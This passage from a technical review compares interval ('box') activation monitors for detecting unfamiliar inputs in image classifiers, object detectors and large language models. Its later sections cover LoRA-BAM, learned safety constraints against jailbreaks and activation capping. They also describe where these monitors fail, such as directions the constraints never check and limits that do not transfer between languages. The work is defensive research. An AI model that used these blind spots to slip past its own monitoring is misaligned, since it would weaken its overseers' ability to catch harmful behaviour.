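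AUROC takes every threshold into account, including ones that would reject half of all normal inputs. FPR95 fixes the threshold, but its 5% false-alarm rate is still too high for many uses. At ten images per second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average. In the example, lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% raises the miss rate from 25% to 37%, so it is more useful to compare miss rates at a false-alarm rate the system can tolerate.

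The share of warnings that are correct is a poor basis for comparing detectors because it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct.

### Giving the box a score

A plain box accepts or rejects, so a test yields one false-alarm rate and one detection rate. Azeem and colleagues tuned several monitors for a digit network to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of normal digits. Here are three of them, including one based on energy, a number calculated from the network's output scores:

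| Monitor | Normal digits accepted | Photographs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 91.0% | 0% |
| Energy | 96.7% | 17% |
| Gaussian intervals | 71.1% | 99% |

The Gaussian monitor detected almost every photograph, but it raised three times as many false alarms as the box. The table does not show how many photographs the box would have detected if it had raised as many false alarms. Azeem and colleagues left the box out of their AUROC comparison because it has no single threshold.

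The enlargement score can be compared with an adjustable threshold. Yahiaoui and colleagues, who also think a yes-or-no verdict makes detectors hard to compare, instead count the neurons outside their ranges or add up how far outside they are. Unlike the enlargement score, both measures rise when many neurons are slightly out of range, but they are zero for every vector inside the box. If the box accepts 98% of normal inputs, no threshold on either measure can lower that to 95%. A threshold on the enlargement score can do so because the score is negative inside the box.

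### The softmax threshold as a box

Classifiers usually turn their output scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The simplest detector warns when the highest probability is below a threshold α. Henzinger and colleagues note that this is a special case of a box monitor on the output layer. The box for each class has the interval [α, 1] for that class's probability and (−∞, ∞) for all the others, so an output vector is inside the predicted class's box exactly when that class has a probability of at least α. The builder chooses α directly and doesn't need to fit the boxes to data.

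Their original experiments compared fitted boxes on hidden layers with softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. With n classes, the highest probability cannot be below 1/n, so they also tried rescaling the threshold to

1/n + α(1 − 1/n),

which turns 0.9 into 0.95 for two classes. The softmax check still did poorly when the network knew only a few classes. A plot for three kinds of clothing suggests why. The network tended to give one class nearly all the probability, or to divide it between two, even for images of an unknown kind.

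This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It did not match the two methods' false-alarm rates, so one method could detect more just by raising more warnings. Henzinger and colleagues also tried using both checks together but found no combination that was clearly better. They suggest this may be because softmax is a special case of their method. That explanation is incomplete, because a box on a hidden layer does not set a minimum for the output probability.

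### Boxes for object detectors

An object detector must both find and name the objects in a picture, which may contain familiar and unfamiliar objects together. *BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) adds box monitors to Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes 1,000 regions of each picture and then classifies them. The monitor, also called BAM, checks each detected object separately and does not require retraining the detector.

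The detector's last two hidden layers describe each region with 1,024 values. BAM records the later layer's vectors for confident detections on the training images, sorts them by predicted class and clusters each class with k-means. The builder chooses a density ρ, which is the intended number of vectors per cluster. A class with m vectors then gets ⌊m/ρ⌋ clusters. Results changed little for ρ between 100 and 300.

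A box fitted to 100 vectors over 1,024 neurons is much too tight to use directly. BAM therefore measures a vector's distance from a box by adding up how far each value lies outside its interval. It sorts normal vectors by their distance to the nearest box and enlarges the boxes until they contain 95% of these vectors. The vectors used for fitting are already inside, so this step needs other normal data, but the paper does not specify whether those data were separate from the test data.

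Wu and colleagues trained detectors on each of two driving datasets, BDD100K and KITTI, using three backbones (the part of the network that first processes the picture). The unfamiliar objects came from three general photo datasets, MS-COCO, OpenImages and PASCAL VOC. They compared BAM with only one other method, VOS, which retrains the detector using artificial outliers and had previously outperformed the standard detectors. The table gives FPR95 with normal objects as positive, so lower is better.

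| Training data and backbone | Method | MS-COCO | OpenImages | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, ResNet-50 | VOS | 48.9% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| | BAM | 37.8% | 31.3% | 47.6% |
| BDD100K, ResNet-101 | VOS | 37.3% | 21.3% | 45.7% |
| | BAM | 23.4% | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| BDD100K, RegNetX | VOS | 42.9% | 34.2% | 46.8% |
| | BAM | 38.9% | 26.7% | 47.7% |
| KITTI, ResNet-50 | VOS | 16.0% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
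| | BAM | 3.7% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| KITTI, ResNet-101 | VOS | 6.1% | 2.4% | 14.5% |
| | BAM | 4.2% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| KITTI, RegNetX | VOS | 12.5% | 5.5% | 14.9% |
| | BAM | 7.5% | 5.1% | 9.9% |

BAM had the lower rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the average fell from 26% to 19%. Wu and colleagues describe 14 of the improvements as larger than 10%. This is true in relative terms, but only seven were larger than ten percentage points.

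On KITTI, the monitor increased processing time from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds. On BDD100K, with 7,000 boxes for cars alone, it increased the time per image by 11%, from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds. Those boxes contain about 14.3 million bounds, 27 times as many numbers as the covariance matrix of the same layer. A union of boxes can therefore lose the memory advantage of a single box.

### Errors in the benchmarks

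These tests assume that the unfamiliar pictures contain no objects from classes the detector knows. If one of them shows a pedestrian and the monitor rightly accepts the detection, the test records a miss.

The five researchers who developed BAM later examined this problem in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They counted objects from known classes in the supposedly unfamiliar collections, according to *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026). *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) gives examples from a benchmark based on PASCAL VOC, where the unfamiliar pictures include people and dining tables, both known classes.

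Suppose a share q of the objects labelled unfamiliar are really familiar, and the monitor accepts 95% of them, as it does other familiar objects. If its true miss rate is M, the test reports

FPR95 = (1 − q)M + 0.95q.

With q = 10%, even a perfect monitor would score 9.5%. For the ResNet-50 detector on BDD100K and MS-COCO, correcting for such an error would reduce VOS's score from 48.9% to 43.8% and BAM's from 37.8% to 31.4%, so BAM's lead would grow slightly. The ranking could still change if the two methods reject the mislabelled objects at different rates, because wrongly rejecting these objects improves a monitor's score.

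Under these assumptions, BAM's score of 1.6% on KITTI and OpenImages is too low to be consistent with an error share of 10%. Either the test contained few mislabelled objects, or BAM rejected many familiar objects because they came from a different dataset.

A detector can also score well by recognising which collection a picture came from instead of the object in it. To check for this, Lee and colleagues scored empty background regions in the normal and unfamiliar pictures. A detector that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 50% on these regions. Their detector, PLUM, stayed within 6 points of 50% in three of four tests, but reached 73.5% when the pictures came from PASCAL VOC and OpenImages. They also cite an earlier finding that most of VOS's advantage disappears when familiar and unfamiliar objects both come from MS-COCO. BAM's tests always took familiar and unfamiliar objects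 from different collections, so they don't show how well it would work when both come from the same one.

Lee and colleagues also found that using one threshold for all objects can produce very uneven false-alarm rates. They grouped objects by their size in the picture and whether they touched its edge. With an overall false-alarm target of 5% on BDD100K, the rate ranged from 0% to 36.6% between groups. PLUM compares each object only with normal objects from the same group, which narrowed the range to between 2.6% and 5.8%. Measuring false alarms by group would also be useful for BAM, which sets its boxes by class but not by size.

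PLUM measures a Mahalanobis distance at the end of the backbone. On BDD100K, this gave an AUROC of 96.3%, compared with 86.6% for the same method on the layer that BAM monitors. Boxes might also work better there than on BAM's layer, but this experiment did not test them. With a ResNet-50 backbone, PLUM's FPR95 was 24.4% on MS-COCO and 13.9% on OpenImages, compared with 45.9% and 37.0% for VOS. PLUM's leads over VOS are about twice as large as BAM's, though the two studies used differently trained detectors.

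### Boxes against other image detectors

Yahiaoui and colleagues make the broadest comparison for image classifiers, again testing a method of their own. They fit boxes to the last hidden layer and to summaries of earlier layers, such as the fraction of image positions where a feature is active. To score an input, they count the values outside the nearest box for each class, then average the counts, weighted by the network's class probabilities. The table compares the method's FPR95 with those of the softmax check and a method that measures the distance to the nearest training vectors.

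| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax | Nearest neighbours | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7% | 24.3% | 20.1% |
| | Near | 48.2% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7% | 53.7% | 42.2% |
| | Near | 54.8% | 61.2% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 35.4% | 27.3% | 22.5% |
| | Near | 54.8% | 60.2% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 51.5% | 34.1% | 22.4% |
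| | Near | 65.7% | 70.9% | 66.2% |

Boxes beat both alternatives on far inputs in every test. On near inputs, the simple softmax check had fewer misses in three of the four tests. The ranking also depends on the measure. For near inputs on the largest dataset, boxes had the better AUROC, 78.6% against 76.0%, but a slightly worse FPR95. SCALE, a method that adjusts the network's activations, beat boxes on this dataset for both near and far inputs, with FPR95s of 59.8% and 16.5% respectively.

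The results above are for ResNets, a common family of image networks. On two transformers, boxes had the best AUROC for near inputs, at 82.3% and 83.0%, compared with 80.1% and 79.0% for the best alternatives. For far inputs, boxes came just behind the leading method.

Watching more layers improved detection of far inputs but worsened detection of near ones. On CIFAR-100, a simpler version of the score reached an AUROC of 83.5% for far inputs and 79.6% for near inputs using the last hidden layer alone. Adding four earlier layers raised the far result to 89.9% but lowered the near result to 76.2%. Testing only far inputs would make the extra neurons look like a clear improvement.

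Yahiaoui and colleagues did not tune their monitor on the benchmark's validation data, which may have put it at a disadvantage. However, they did try different layers, features and clustering methods on the CIFAR test collections. Some results for the other methods came from earlier papers or the benchmark's public table, so the methods were not all tuned equally.

Fewer comparisons come from people without a stake in one of the methods. Azeem and colleagues did not develop the box monitor, but two of them had worked on the Gaussian monitor. They tuned every monitor by random search in the test on CIFAR-10 photographs. The box monitor detected no photographs even though it was allowed to reject many more digits, so the search may have missed better settings.

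They then tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters. The box was the best of the four at detecting noise and most perturbations, though not inverted colours. But the tuning was unequal this time, because they used random search for the Gaussian monitor and grid search for two of the others. When they tried the box on a CIFAR-10 network, it ran out of memory on machines with 190 GB. Henzinger and colleagues had run box monitors on CIFAR-10 using a laptop with 8 GB, so the failure probably had more to do with the implementation or settings than the method.

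The hardware can change how detectors rank. Azeem and colleagues found that two Mahalanobis detectors had an AUROC of 100% for CIFAR-10 photographs on a GPU and about 47% on a CPU. They traced the gap to tiny rounding differences that greatly changed the estimated covariance matrix. A box is less vulnerable because fitting it requires only minimum and maximum values.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

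A monitor may be intended to detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions, and many evaluations mix the two. Suppose a test produces these results:

| Inputs | Number | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar class, right answer | 810 | 27 |
| Familiar class, wrong answer | 90 | 45 |
| Unfamiliar class, always a wrong answer | 100 | 60 |

When tested as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, the monitor catches 60% of them and raises false alarms on 72 of 900 familiar images, or 8%. When tested as a detector of wrong predictions, it catches 105 of 190, or 55%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. The 45 warnings about familiar but misclassified images count as false alarms in the first test and as correct detections in the second. Henzinger and colleagues counted such warnings as correct.

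A network can still give the right answer on an unfamiliar input. It may read a digit correctly after someone increases the contrast, yet Azeem and colleagues' tests count a missing warning as a failure. They recognise a similar problem with a traffic sign that shows a truck. A network trained on CIFAR-10 can correctly answer "truck" even though it has never seen traffic signs, and they recommend excluding such cases. *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, reports that 34.9% of its unfamiliar data led to hallucinations.

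In *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need* (2023), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued for attention to wrong predictions. Azeem and colleagues credit them with suggesting that monitors should also detect these, and added a category for this. The category contains only images altered to mislead the network, so it does not measure how well a monitor catches ordinary mistakes. With the settings tuned for CIFAR-10 photographs, the box monitor detected 16% of the altered images. The energy monitor detected 63% and raised fewer false alarms.

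The two targets also call for different training data. BAM records every confident detection, right or wrong, under its predicted class. Unlike a monitor built only from correct classifications, it therefore tends to accept mistakes that the detector also made on the training images.

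## Applying interval monitors to large language models

The monitors tested so far watch networks that process one image at a time. A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a separate activation vector for every token. Llama2-7B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 values. A 500-token prompt therefore produces 16,000 activation vectors containing about 66 million values in total.

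A language model also has no short list of classes. It predicts the next token, which Llama2-7B picks from a vocabulary of 32,000. A builder could fit a box for each token, but most tokens occur too rarely to provide enough vectors. The practical alternative is to cluster the vectors without labels, fit a box to each cluster, and accept a new vector if it lies in any box. This removes the check against the predicted class, which in the toy network caught a vector that lay inside the box of the wrong class.

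### Choosing which tokens to watch

In models of this kind, a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses this vector to judge whether a sentence is safe. With one vector per text, the false-alarm calculation is the same as for images. But the last vector mainly serves to predict the next token, and it may retain little trace of something odd in the middle of a long prompt.

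*Beyond fine-tuning* (Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues, 2024) averages the vectors of all tokens, which can hide a brief deviation. Suppose a neuron's values have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently from token to token. Over a 100-token text, the neuron's average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a single token pushes the neuron 10 standard deviations from its usual value, the average moves by only 0.1, which is within ordinary variation. If every token shifts the neuron by 0.5, the average moves by five of its standard deviations, which is much easier to detect.

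The spread of the averages also depends on the length of the text. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation of the average is 0.32 for 10 tokens and 0.03 for 1,000. A box fitted to texts of mixed length gets its bounds mainly from the short texts, so it is much too loose for the long ones. The builder can avoid this by fitting separate boxes for different lengths.

### Checking every token

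Checking every token can catch brief deviations, but it gives the monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm. If each token has a probability p of causing one, and the tokens are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in T tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

| False-alarm rate per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
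| 0.002% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

False alarms tend to cluster within texts, so fewer texts are affected than the table suggests. The upper limit T × p still holds. To guarantee false alarms in at most 1% of 500-token texts, the builder needs a false-alarm rate of 0.002% per token. By the earlier ranking argument, a plain box over 4,096 neurons would need about 410 million recorded vectors to reach that rate. Even that many might be too few, because tokens from the same text resemble each other.

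Calibrating on whole texts, like the whole drives earlier, needs only 99 held-out texts for a 1% limit on false alarms. But the threshold must exceed the highest score in nearly every normal text, so a single token has to be very unusual to trigger a warning.

The limit also holds only on average across texts. Suppose half the texts have 100 tokens and half have 1,000, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of texts overall. If every token is equally likely to trigger a false alarm, the rate is about 0.2% for short texts and 1.8% for long ones.

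### Neurons with very large values

In a wide range of language models, a few neurons take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, as *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) documented. *House of Cards* (2024) found these massive activations on the first token of a text in some model families and on the special start-of-text token in others.

More recent measurements show the same pattern. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, fed random tokens to LLaMA-3.2-1B and found values of around 400 on the first token but not on the others. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the effect in Qwen3-4B to a single layer. From that layer on, the first token's vector is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others and hardly changes from one input to another.

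The largest activations vary in size between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B. The 2024 study found massive activations in Llama-3-8B, so the measured maximum may depend on which tokens a study includes. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found none in some models.

These values can make one interval of a box useless. Suppose a neuron stays between −1 and 1 on ordinary tokens but reaches 400 on the first token. A single box for all tokens gives that neuron the interval [−1, 400]. If a later token drives the neuron to 100, the token's enlargement score on that neuron is about −0.5, well inside the interval. The builder can fit a separate box to the first token or leave that token out. Leaving it out loses little because its vector is nearly the same for every input.

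Averaging over tokens creates a different problem, because the neuron's average then depends mostly on the length of the text. The first token adds 400/T to the average in a text of T tokens, which is 40 for 10 tokens and 2 for 200. The monitor therefore warns about any text shorter than those it was built from.

Large values can also distort distances. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare vectors, depends only on their directions and equals 1 when the directions match. Take two vectors of 2,048 values that both have 400 in the same position and unrelated values of about 1 everywhere else. Their similarity is about

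400² / (400² + 2,047) ≈ 0.99,

even though they agree in only one position. A box handles this case better, because the enlargement score measures each neuron against its own range.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In the nine models where the largest dimension held more than 1% of the total variance, comparing the rank order of the values matched reference judgements of sentence similarity better than cosine similarity did, by 0.053 in rank correlation. In the other ten, no alternative to cosine similarity gave a useful improvement. The tests measured sentence similarity, but a monitor that uses distances has the same weakness.

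How much this matters depends on the model. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. A builder can measure this share before choosing a distance.

Many language models divide each vector by the root mean square of its values before its next use. In the example with 2,048 values, this reduces the value of 400 to about 45 and the others from about 1 to about 0.1, before the layer applies its learned weights. Recording activations after this rescaling therefore limits the extremes, but the first token still looks unlike the rest.

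### LoRA-BAM

*LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adapts BAM, the box monitor for object detectors, to language models. The monitor is designed to reject questions outside the subject on which a model was fine-tuned. It avoids watching thousands of neurons by using a small set of values that the fine-tuning creates.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves a layer's original weights W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, so that for an input x the layer computes

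W₀x + BAx.

The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands them back to full size. LoRA-BAM monitors the r numbers in Ax. In the experiment, r is 32, so each LoRA layer supplies 32 values. The paper refers to a single LoRA-modified projection layer but does not identify the layer, state how many boxes it used or explain how it combined the vectors of different tokens.

Salimbeni and colleagues had already shown that these values are useful. They attached matrices with r = 16 at two places in every layer of Llama2-7B and joined the results. They report 2,048 values in total, but the product they print, 32 × 2 × 16, is 1,024. When they used a Mahalanobis distance to tell anatomy questions from the medical exam questions used in fine-tuning, the AUROC was 73% on the LoRA values and 31%, worse than guessing, on the model's last layer. Operators usually merge the small matrices into the original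 weights before deployment to save time, but this kind of monitor requires them to keep the matrices separate.

LoRA-BAM groups the vectors from the fine-tuning questions with k-means and fits a box to each cluster. It then widens each box by Δ × σ on both sides of every dimension, where σ is the standard deviation of that dimension within the cluster and Δ is the same for all dimensions and clusters. The builder adjusts Δ until the boxes accept 95% of a calibration set of medical questions. Zero-width intervals stay at zero width because their σ is zero.

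The method also adds a penalty to the fine-tuning. Another language model rewords each question, and the penalty grows with the distance between the LoRA values of the original and the reworded version. This should stop the monitor from rejecting a familiar question because it is worded differently.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters that was fine-tuned on medical entrance-exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset. The unfamiliar questions were 100 from each of five subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The table shows the share of questions each monitor rejected. Lower is better for the reworded medical questions, and higher is better for the rest.

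| Fine-tuning | Monitor | Reworded medical | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Boxes, Δ = 1 | 9% | 22% | 34% | 39% | 55% | 54% |
| | Mahalanobis | 6% | 24% | 52% | 35% | 81% | 97% |
| | Cosine | 5% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 67% | 96% |
| With penalty | Boxes, calibrated | 3% | 55% | 58% | 91% | 95% | 84% |
| | Mahalanobis | 7% | 25% | 49% | 35% | 96% | 77% |
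| | Cosine | 9% | 17% | 41% | 26% | 97% | 81% |

After the modified fine-tuning, the boxes had the fewest false alarms and the best detection on every subject except law. With 100 questions, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the boxes' nine-point lead over Mahalanobis distance on biology could be due to chance, but their leads on anatomy and nutrition are too large for that.

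After standard fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance outperformed the boxes on four of the five subjects and raised fewer false alarms. The boxes' advantage therefore depends on changing how the model is trained. Wu and colleagues argue that the penalty limits how far the boxes have to grow, but the measurements don't clearly support this. At Δ = 1, the boxes rejected 40% of the reworded questions after the modified training, compared with 9% after standard training. The penalty may have reduced σ, in which case the same Δ would give a smaller margin.

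In the LoRA-BAM experiment, boxes separated medical questions from other subjects in one small model. Wu and colleagues used few random seeds and plan to test models of up to 70 billion parameters. Another obstacle is that a general-purpose assistant is supposed to answer questions about law and nutrition as well as medicine, so a change of subject is no reason to warn. Its developer would be more interested in detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Jailbreaks may use ordinary words about ordinary subjects, and the experiment did not include any.

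The experiment also didn't test whether the model answered the rejected questions wrongly. Salimbeni and colleagues did try to detect wrong answers, but on the medical questions their LoRA distance had an AUROC of only 53%. Adding a measure of the model's uncertainty about its answer raised this to 59%.

A limited search found only one box monitor for language models, LoRA-BAM, and no published test of plain boxes on a frontier language model. It therefore found no direct evidence of how often a box over thousands of neurons would raise false alarms on a frontier model's normal traffic.

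### Learning boundaries from labelled examples

A box has to bound every neuron because its builder has only normal data and doesn't know where the bad vectors will be. A builder who has examples of both safe and unsafe text can instead learn a few boundaries that separate them. Chen, As and Krause do this with a method called SaP, for Safety Polytope. It accepts a vector f if

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ  for every k from 1 to K,

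where φₖ is a learned direction and ξₖ a learned limit. A box over d neurons is a special case with 2d constraints that each involve one neuron. Computing the convex hull of the safe vectors would not need unsafe examples, but the time that the standard algorithm takes grows roughly as N^(d/2) for N vectors, which is hopeless for thousands of dimensions.

SaP therefore learns the constraints as a classifier. Training penalises a safe example for every constraint it violates or only narrowly satisfies. It assigns each unsafe example to one constraint and penalises it unless it clearly violates that constraint. An extra layer first recombines the activations into features that are easier to separate. About 20 constraints were enough for Llama2-7B and 30 for the other two models tested, compared with 8,192 bounds for a box over 4,096 neurons.

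Most of the experiments use the constraints to correct the model instead of raising a warning. Before the model produces each token, SaP looks for a small change to the activation vector that satisfies all the constraints. Chen, As and Krause trained it on examples of the three most effective attacks against each model and tested it on nine attack methods:

| Model | Successful attacks without SaP | With SaP |
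|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

The models' MMLU scores hardly changed. But many attacks on Ministral-8B produced incoherent replies, so the low success rate does not mean the model responded sensibly.

The same constraints worked less well as a monitor. When Chen and colleagues used them to reject requests, Ministral-8B's MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, which suggests a very high false-alarm rate on ordinary exam questions. Even with labels, developers still need to calibrate the monitor on the kind of traffic the model will receive.

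Learned constraints also tie the monitor to dangers that have already been labelled. If 30 constraints act directly on 4,096 activations, there are at least 4,066 perpendicular directions in which a vector can move any distance without affecting any constraint. With a box, a large enough move in any of these directions would trigger a warning. SaP's extra layer makes the geometry more complicated, but training still provides no incentive to place a boundary where there were no unsafe examples. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), which builds on SaP, reports that its learned constraints converged to two planes, so a good fit to the labels may require very few boundaries.

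### Capping activations along one direction

A developer who knows which direction matters can set a bound on activations along that direction alone. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from slipping out of their usual role as a helpful assistant. They had three models play 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and averaged each model's activations for each character. A model's assistant axis points from the mean of these character averages to its average activation during ordinary replies.

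Activation capping prevents the model's position along this axis from falling too low. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted value, each activation vector h becomes

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

If h · v is 3 and τ is 5, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises h · v to exactly 5. If h · v is already above 5, nothing changes. The rule amounts to a single interval, [τ, ∞), and it corrects violations as Ranger does for hardware faults.

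Lu and colleagues applied the cap to every token, at eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B. It cut harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They set τ at the 25th percentile of a large sample of replies, most of them in character. That threshold is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, so a monitor that warned whenever a value fell below τ would often raise false alarms. Such a strict limit is workable for capping because a value just below it needs only a small correction.

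The limit does not transfer well between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the average position of ordinary replies from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Only the English average was above the limit calibrated on English, so the cap would alter ordinary behaviour in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text online. The axis also varied between languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate English measurements. Boxes fitted to data from only one language may also transfer poorly.

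Monitoring a single direction takes little calibration data and avoids the false alarms that thousands of separate bounds would cause, but it misses every change perpendicular to that direction. Even along the axis, position is only a rough guide to harm. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, although the model gave more harmful answers as a demon. They also note that none of their models is a frontier model.
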